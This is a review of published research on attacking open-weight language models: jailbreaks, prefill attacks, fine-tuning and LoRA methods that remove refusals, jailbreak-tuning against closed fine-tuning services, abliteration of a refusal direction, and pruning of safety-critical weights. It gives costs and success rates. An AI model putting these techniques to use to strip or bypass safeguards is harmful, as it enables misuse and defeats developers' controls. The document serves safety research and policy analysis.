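# Cheap red-teaming of open-weight language models: the published record and what it says about new releases

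## Open-weight models, refusal training and how attacks on them are scored

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine what text the model produces in response to any input. The developer of an open-weight model has published this file, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an app, a website or an API (a channel for requests from other people's software). Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find where its safeguards fail. An open-weight model's safeguards have to withstand attackers who have a complete copy of the model.

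The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models whose weights, training data and code are all free for any use. Much of what people call "open source" AI falls short of that last level. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no training code. The missing training code makes little difference to an attacker, since the attacks need only the weights.

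### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that serves a closed model can add protections outside the model. It can screen users' prompts and the model's replies, log use, check who its customers are and ban those who abuse the service. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic says it banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, some of them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

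A developer cannot enforce filters or later fixes on a copy of a model running on someone else's machine. It can ship a filter along with the weights, but the user need not run it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such filters valuable but trivial to disable. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take down a listing, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it does not remove existing copies.

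The same freedom makes these models useful, because researchers can study their internals and users can keep sensitive data on their own hardware. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. The dispute matters more as open models become more capable, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

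With the outer protections gone, what remains is whatever the developer trained into the weights.

### Refusal training, and what it leaves in place

Developers build a language model in stages. The largest by far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of its core knowledge comes from this stage, as Casper and colleagues note, and that includes any harmful knowledge in the text. In refusal training, which comes late, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests by training it further on examples of good behaviour, or on human or automated preferences between rival answers.

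A language model picks each token based on the request and what it has already written. According to Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, safety training often works by making the words of a refusal very likely right after a harmful request. This can change how an answer begins without changing what the model knows about chemistry or programming. Removing that knowledge is much harder, and researchers have had limited success.

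A simple experiment shows that a model may refuse a request it is able to answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023. None succeeded on a single try. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting, under which the model's answers vary. Half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest automatic judge counted as harmful, and a rough check by hand gave 42%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. Their caution is warranted because they tested one old model, nobody had validated the judge for this use, and some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as harmful.

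A refusal also does not show that the model could have answered the request. Once the refusal is removed, the model answers from whatever it learned in pretraining, and the result may be a competent answer or confident nonsense.

### What attackers want, and what they control

People often run together three quite different aims:

- **Getting an answer once.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The weights stay as they were, so the next conversation starts with the refusals intact.
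- **Removing the refusals for good.** Here the attacker changes the weights, by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or by editing them directly. The product is a new model that complies with everyone, and its maker can share it. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models whose refusals someone has edited out.
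- **Teaching new harmful ability.** This takes training on material that the model had not mastered. When developers or evaluators do it deliberately, to measure the worst case, the name for it is malicious fine-tuning.

If someone strips a model's refusals in an afternoon, that is strong evidence that the refusals were fragile, but it is not evidence that the model can design a weapon. A model that resists every clever prompt may still lose its refusals after brief fine-tuning.

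How far an attacker can get depends on which parts of the process lie within reach.

| What the attacker controls | With a closed model | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| The user prompt | Yes, under the company's filters and monitoring | Yes, unobserved |
| The system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation) | The company writes it in a consumer app; API customers can often write their own | Yes |
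| The start of the model's answer | Some APIs allow it | Yes |
| The weights | No, though some companies offer fine-tuning on their own servers | Yes |

Open weights therefore add one new level, the weights themselves, and make control over the other three unconditional. Control over the start of the answer is important because, if refusal training works mainly on the first few words, an attacker who writes those words (a prefill) bypasses it. Having the weights also lets an attacker calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's answer, and so search automatically for prompts that get past the refusals. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open models in this way to find flaws in similar closed ones.

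### Test sets and judges

To compare attacks, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals and the harmful answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer under a stated attack and a stated number of tries. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful, such as gibberish or a lecture on another subject.

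Three lists are used repeatedly. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them as a common standard. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, ranging from cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons to harassment, misinformation and copyright violation. A hundred of the text items are "contextual", meaning they come with specific background material. One of the researchers tried to accomplish a sample of 20 contextual items with an ordinary search engine, spending ten minutes on each, and managed none. In the same test on AdvBench, an older list, half the attempts succeeded.

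*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence and sexual content. The team chose questions with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. This makes grading easier and publication safer, but a high score, while it shows a failure to refuse, is little evidence that the model provides anything hard to find elsewhere.

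For *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, all meant to be "single-use", with no legitimate reason to ask. They argue that many items on earlier lists are ambiguous, and point out that deleting one word from one StrongREJECT prompt leaves a request that any developer would allow and that still serves the original purpose. An attack that only rephrases requests politely will look very powerful on such a list. In their tests, many jailbreaks that had seemed very effective on older lists did much worse on ClearHarm.

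Researchers then automate the grading, because there are usually thousands of answers. The crudest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. This can badly overstate how well an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, gave them to three small open models, and translated the answers back into English. Keyword matching scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's grading instructions scored the same answers at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 answers they inspected from one of the models, the model had simply translated the request back.

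Better judges are themselves language models, and they differ in what they count. Mazeika and colleagues trained one to mark a success whenever the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, so that broken malicious code still counts. They wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence. Souly and colleagues wanted competence in the score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

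Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, but a refusal scores zero. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Researchers who want a success rate must pick a cut-off, and studies pick different ones.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with paid human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was negatively correlated with the raters' ranking (−0.39, where 1 is full agreement and −1 is an exact reversal). The StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges were each off by less than 0.03 on average. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT themselves, but its margin over keyword matching is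 too wide for that to explain. Agreement with raters still does not show whether an answer would actually help an attacker.

A good average can also hide errors that fall unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, the judge will on average report

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

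Two models that both truly fail half the time can get different scores from a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second, the measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%. Readers would conclude that the second model is safer, although the whole difference comes from grading errors.

### One try or many

The number of tries can matter more than the choice of judge, and can make the same model look nearly safe or nearly defenceless under the same attack. If each try at a request has a 5% chance of success and tries are independent, all K tries fail with probability 0.95^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^K. That probability is 5% for one try, about 23% for 5, 64% for 20 and 99.7% for 115.

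This formula generally can't convert a single-try score into a best-of-many score, because requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed, the single-try score is again 5%, but the best-of-115 score is about 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of this kind in older Llama 2 models. As they made the sampling more random, the average single-try score stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, while the best-of-49 score rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

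Published comparisons have given competing attacks unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The study's method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also made a set of plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and the success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, but with a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

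Making more attempts at a request also raises the chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 115 harmless answers to one request will produce at least one false success about 69% of the time.

Reporting a best-of-many score is reasonable, because someone with a copy of the weights can try as often as their hardware allows without a company noticing and closing their account. But a comparison must give every attack the same number of tries, and the plain request must get that number too. Struppek and colleagues, for example, allowed 115 tries per request in their prefill study and also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

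## Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Refusal training is itself a form of fine-tuning, and anyone with a copy of the weights can continue it in another direction. The mechanics are the same for the developer and the attacker. The trainer supplies pairs, each made up of a request and the answer the model ought to give. A program works out how likely the model is to produce each answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make it likelier, many times over. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

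−Σ log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the released weights, p is the probability the model gives to the answer, and the sum runs over all the pairs. In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, whereas an attacker pairs them with compliant answers.

Safety training takes far more work than some of the fine-tuning attacks that try to undo it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models of that name, describes three kinds of safety training for the chat version. The model first learned from sample answers to hostile prompts. It then went through reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), with a separate model scoring its answers for safety. Finally, it learned to give the safer answers it had produced when told to be responsible, without needing that instruction. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the safety data at about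 100,000 examples. Some of the attacks on the same model used 10 examples.

### How a small add-on changes a large model

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes of memory on GPUs, the chips used to train and run these models, for a model with 65 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use.

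A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and turns it into a new list, Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output h becomes

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer chooses a small value for r, which is called the rank. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training changes only the numbers in A and B.

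A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67.1 million values. At rank 16, B and A each hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 values, so there are 262,144 values to train, or 0.39% of the number in W.

This saving limits what the add-on can do. Everything it does has to pass through 16 numbers, so it can shift the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, whereas full retraining could shift it in thousands. Sixteen have usually been enough to remove refusals, which fits with the idea that refusing depends on a rather small part of what the model computes.

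Storing the unchanged weights at lower precision also saves memory. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory at 8 bits per weight, and at least 35 at 4 bits. The job can therefore fit on a single large GPU.

The finished add-on is also easy to share. Volkov's take up less than 100 megabytes, and anyone who has the same model can attach one without repeating the training.

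### The 2023 experiments

In October 2023, three teams reported how little it took to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned all three sizes, including the 70-billion-parameter version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They trained a LoRA adapter on machine-written pairs of harmful requests and answers, which Volkov later counted at about 5,000. Generating the data and renting one GPU cost less than $200.

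The original 70B model refused 744 of the team's own 783 questions (95%), and the altered model refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench (about 1%). For a fairer baseline, the team also tried a simple jailbreak on the unaltered models. They still refused 35% to 55% of the time, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused nothing.

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) did the same to the 13B version, again for less than $200 and without reducing its general ability. They used about 18,000 pairs, which Volkov describes as lower in quality.

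Yang and colleagues needed only 100 examples, rather than thousands, and about one hour on one GPU. They called the attack "shadow alignment" and tried it on eight models from five organisations, retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions, and the retrained models to between 98.0% and 99.5%. The team also varied the number of examples for Llama 2-Chat 13B. The rate rose from zero to 93.0% with 50 examples, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500.

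Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on as few as 10 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. The test set had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers graded 5.

| What the model trained on | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
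|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 72.1% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 16.1% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 12.1% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 18.8% | not tested |

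The starting rates varied slightly with the system prompt used for each dataset but never exceeded 5.5%. For the obedience examples, the table shows the worst result among several training lengths. The attack on Llama 2 with 10 harmful examples took five gradient steps.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about 11 categories of crime, but they do seem to teach it to answer. Yang and colleagues tested this directly with questions from three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) that they had left out of the training data. Their training examples were also all in English and one question long, yet the altered Llama model gave forbidden answers to 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. In 28 of 30 trial conversations, a model that had given an unsafe first answer gave another in the second round. Lermen and colleagues had a similar result. Their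 model refused only 1.9% of the full list of questions, which included 103 about copyright, a subject missing from their training data.

Removing a model's refusals would matter much less if the training also ruined its abilities. The teams that checked for this used standard benchmarks. Lermen and colleagues' 70B model went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common sense. Across six benchmarks, the average scores of Yang and colleagues' eight models changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Individual scores changed more, and one model lost over six points on a test of everyday physical reasoning. These benchmarks test whether a model still works in general, but they do not measure skill at anything dangerous. Yang and colleagues came somewhat closer by having two people read the altered 13B Llama model's answers, of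 which they rated 76% extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. These ratings judged only the content of the answers, and nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked.

The refusal counts may also be too low. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals on AdvBench by searching for stock phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. A model that has learned a new style may also refuse in new words. The true AdvBench figure could therefore be higher than 1%, but it is unlikely to be much higher, because a person read all 886 answers to the team's other list and added any refusals the phrase search had missed. Yang and colleagues also checked by hand, while Qi and colleagues used a language model as judge. All three teams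 saw refusals fall sharply, though their percentages are not directly comparable because they used different questions and definitions of failure.

### Losing refusals by accident

The last three rows of the table involve no attacker. Qi and colleagues trained the models on popular public datasets, as a business might to adapt a model to its needs. For Llama 2, they used the officially recommended settings and went through each dataset once. The share of harmful answers still rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from about 5% to 24% or 32%.

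They suggest two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. The same weights serve many purposes, so learning a new task can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and new data with few refusals won't correct this. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A dataset of tens of thousands of instructions, each followed by a response that carries it out, trains the model to comply, and it may then comply with requests it used to decline.

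The experiments cannot separate the two, and both may contribute. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which Qi and colleagues attribute to larger and less stable changes in the weights. More passes through the data did not reliably increase the damage, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. In both models and on every dataset, refusals weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. The developers' safety examples may have covered those categories thinly.

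Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly restored safety. With 500 safety examples mixed into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

How far this carries over to later models is less settled. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their attack with plain fine-tuning on harmless data. The plain fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, from 94% to 88% on AdvBench and from 79% to 35% on Sorry-Bench, another list of harmful requests. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that harmless data did only limited damage to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen3 8B, a 2025 Alibaba model, across all the training settings they tried. Accidental damage is clearly possible, but its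 size varies greatly with the model, the data and the test. A company that adapts an open model for a school tutoring app, for example, has to test the adapted version, because the developer's safety results apply to the original weights.

### Llama 3 in minutes

Llama 3 came out in 2024, after these results were public. *Badllama 3*, by Volkov of Palisade Research, reports removing Llama 3's refusals with standard LoRA training on one GPU. The 8B version took 5 minutes and cost less than $0.50, and the 70B version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to 1 minute for the 8B version and 30 minutes for the 70B version. The 8B attack also ran in half an hour on a free online computing service. Palisade was also behind much of the Lermen and Gade work.

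The 2023 attack on the 13B Llama 2 model had taken tens of hours. Much of the gain since then came from general progress in training software, including a more efficient way of organising the calculation, which Volkov credits with an eightfold saving. These improvements were meant to help ordinary users adapt models cheaply, but they also made the attack cheaper. The prices cover only GPU time because Volkov reused the training data from the two earlier projects.

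The altered models complied with HarmBench's standard requests about as often as models under the strongest jailbreaks in that benchmark. They did poorly on requests for copyrighted text, as all known attacks do, and their scores on multiple-choice exams fell only slightly. Volkov acknowledges that attack success "measures an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply", and that a model can score high even if its answers are gibberish. He thought the answers looked reasonably good to the naked eye and planned a proper comparison for the next version. *Badllama 3* is therefore better evidence of how quickly refusals can be removed than of how useful the resulting model would be to a criminal.

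### Fine-tuning closed models, and training on a jailbreak

Customers can indirectly change a closed model's weights if its developer sells fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy on its own servers, and the customer can then send requests to that copy. Qi and colleagues used such a service to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 examples for less than $0.20.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 340 examples to remove its refusals. The share of harmful answers to 59 test requests rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The team estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests. The model's MMLU score fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, although it lost three points on a test of common-sense reasoning. The example answers came from a version of Llama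 2 70B whose refusals someone had already removed, so the team used an open model to attack a more capable closed one.

The test requests came from the same pool as the training requests, which inflates the result. Fine-tuning also weakened refusals on 16 harder requests from outside that pool, but did not remove them all. The altered GPT-4 answered 10 straight away and the other 6 only after the team had steered the conversation for a few turns. The same steering had no effect on the original model.

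OpenAI worked with the team and began filtering some of the harmful inputs, but the team's own training examples still got through at the time of publication. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in California, then focused mainly on attacking fine-tuning services with this kind of screening. Its method, jailbreak-tuning, combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, two attacks that researchers had mostly studied separately. The attacker adds the same jailbreak text to every harmful request in the training data, which trains the model to comply when that text is present. The attacker then adds the text to requests when using the trained model. To get past the screening, FAR.AI mixed a small number of harmful examples with many harmless ones.

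Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported FAR.AI's first results on four models in *Illusory Safety*, published in February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were closed models. The fourth was an open-weight version of Llama 70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model, R1, a process called distillation. The team graded answers with StrongREJECT. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The team had not yet fine-tuned the full R1, which is almost ten times the size of the distilled model.

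A study that reports only scores could easily choose an attack that does more damage to the model. A different version of the attack on the distilled model got the automatic grader's highest score, over 93%, and cut refusals to 1.7%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers were much worse. They reported the lower-scoring attack instead, after checking that its answers were typically detailed and that some still included reasoning.

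The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, followed in July 2025. It added more closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared ten combinations of training and prompting. For most of the closed models, the team used only 100 harmful examples. Trained on these unmodified examples, diluted as before, GPT-4o scored about 0.35 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. When each request included a harmless instruction about style, the score doubled to 0.7 or more. With jailbreaks that exploit conflicts between helpfulness and safety training, every model scored close to the maximum. Several strong jailbreaks used only as prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. Three of the four OpenAI models tested kept their MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell under every kind of fine-tuning.

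Murphy and colleagues say they do not fully know why adding a jailbreak makes such a difference. The guess in the February report was that it concentrates the training on one weak point instead of spreading it thinly. The July results offer some support, since jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in training, but the team cautions that there were few data points.

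Jailbreak-tuning helps attackers less when they have the model's weights, because nobody screens their training data and they don't need to hide a few harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it produced clearly more harmful models than plain harmful examples did when there were as few as 10 harmful examples or training was brief. With enough data and training, all the methods reached about the same high level of harmfulness. Jailbreak-tuning therefore mainly reduces the data and training these attackers need, whereas for a customer of a closed service it can determine whether the attack works at all. The company running that service can still defend against it, since according to *Illusory Safety*, a simple filter on the finished model's replies would have stopped the attacks it describes.

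### Whether newer models hold out longer

Policy arguments still rely on the 2023 experiments. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) want to keep the most capable models from public download, partly because a safety evaluation of a released model reveals little about altered copies. They cite the Qi, Lermen, Gade, Yang and Zhan papers for this, and summarise the cost of removing safety training as a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars. That summary combines figures from different experiments. The Llama 2 attacks that cost up to $200 used thousands of examples, while those that used 100 or fewer took about an hour of GPU time or less. If anything, the summary overstates the cost. The larger problem is that every model in those five papers dates from 2023 or earlier.

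Model generations may differ, but the evidence is slight and hard to interpret. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning. The method treats the difference in weights between the base model and its safety-trained version as the part that carries safety, and pulls the LoRA changes back towards it in the layers where they deviate most. Llama 2-Chat 7B needed this correction in about 11% of its layers, and Llama 3 8B in up to 35%. Hsu and colleagues connect the number of layers with the strength of a model's original safety training.

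On the same 100 harmful examples, they had also trained Llama 3 at 20 times the learning rate they used for Llama 2. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. Llama 3's refusals may have been harder to remove and so needed larger adjustments. But larger adjustments also do more damage, which could by itself explain why more layers needed repair. Telling these explanations apart would require training both models at a range of learning rates and recording where each one stops refusing. An attacker can raise the learning rate with no extra effort, and *Badllama 3* shows how quickly fine-tuning removed Llama 3's refusals in practice.

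Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, by contrast, report that in several cases the more recent models looked more vulnerable to jailbreak-tuning. Their clearest example is a pair of Google models. Replacing the diluted training data with purely harmful data raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 50 percentage points but that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, probably because the diluted data had already brought the newer model near the top of the scale. Both models are closed and come from one company, so they are weak evidence for a general trend.

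Tests on more recent open models have mostly found the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports LoRA training with just 10 harmful examples on three small and mid-sized models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen families. The attack succeeded on more than 70% of requests to the Gemma model and 72% to 79% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B. It also succeeded often on a 14B Qwen model, so greater size gave little protection. Because *RefusalGuard* presents a defence, its developers had some incentive to report a weak baseline, but the figures are in line with what other teams found.

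Guo and colleagues tested the widest range of models, including 13 open ones with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and 3 closed ones. Their attack fine-tunes a model on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, with each answer altered to open with the first words of a refusal and then answer the question anyway. The model learns that those words need not lead to a refusal, so it may respond to a harmful request by starting to decline and then complying in the same sentence.

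They explain the effect with a simplified model of what goes on inside the network once it has produced the opening words. Its internal state h is a mixture of two parts:

h = ρ × (refusal part) + (1 − ρ) × (question part)

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the opening words commit the model to refusing. If ρ is 0, the opening words make no difference. If ρ is 1, the state is the same for every question, so what the model learns from harmless questions applies equally to harmful ones. Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the attack's effectiveness that rises with ρ. Training on harmless questions should therefore carry over better to harmful ones when a model's refusals depend more on a few stock words. The proof assumes that the two parts add up in this simple way. The result fits Struppek and colleagues' point about prefills, that much of safety training's effect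 is on the first words of an answer.

The models' safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average. The most recent open model with published figures in the main results is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its score fell from 99.6% to 43.5% on AdvBench, from 85.5% to 24.1% on Sorry-Bench and from 99.1% to 45.8% on a list derived from company usage policies. Qwen2.5 32B scored higher after fine-tuning, at 65.8% on AdvBench. On one list, plain fine-tuning lowered an older Qwen model's score more than the special method did. Guo and colleagues made no attempt to preserve the models' general abilities, so their scores are weaker evidence about a usable "uncensored" model than the Llama 2 studies are.

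After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on only harmless data, it still gave safe replies to between a quarter and a half of harmful requests. That remaining resistance reflects the limits of their attack, because OpenAI had already removed it with a more direct one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

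## Editing refusals out of the weights without training

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed how to remove refusals without training the model on examples of compliance. They traced refusals in 13 open chat models to a signal inside each one and deleted that signal from the weights. People now call this kind of edit abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

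### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each number. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and that a concept is stronger the further the point lies along its direction.

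Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations just before the answer began. For every layer and several token positions, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, which gave many candidate directions. They used 32 more requests of each kind to help choose one direction per model. The chosen direction had to stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

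Removing the direction takes one formula, known as a projection:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here x is the list of activations, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then r̂ · x is 3, and removing the part of x along r̂ while leaving the rest unchanged gives x′ = (0, 4).

The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the team applied the formula at every layer and token, the refusals largely disappeared. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

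The two experiments together show that this direction controls refusals in these models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families. The experiments do not establish what the direction represents, which Arditi and colleagues say could be "harm" or "danger". They describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such directions.

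### Making the edit permanent

Changing activations while a model runs requires special software, but an attacker can build the same change into the weights. Everything in the activations comes from matrices that add their output to the running list, and part of each matrix's output may lie along the refusal direction. Subtracting that part from the matrix stops it from adding anything in that direction. Once every such matrix is edited, the direction never appears in the activations, whatever the prompt. Arditi and colleagues prove that the edited weights give exactly the same results as removing the direction while the model runs.

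The attacker needs a list of harmful requests, but no harmful answers or training run. Volkov, who compared this edit with fine-tuning on Llama 3, notes that the work consists of running the model, recording its activations and searching for the best place to take the direction from. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

They measured success on HarmBench's 159 standard test requests. The three edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of them, compared with 7% to 9.5% before the edit. The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt. With Meta's default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edit succeeded on 22.6% of requests for the 7B model, 6.9% for the 13B and 4.4% for the 70B. Without that prompt, the figures were 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%. An attacker can leave the prompt out, so the figures without it are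 the relevant ones for an attack.

### Safety in a small share of the weights

A few months earlier, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, had studied how many of a model's weights its refusals depend on. They scored every weight in Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B for its importance to refusals and, separately, for its importance to ordinary answers, and looked for weights that ranked high on the first score but not the second. They call these "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single weight.

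Setting fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero raised attack success from 0 to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing ranks, the independent directions in which a matrix can shift its output, had a similar effect. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, had to be removed.

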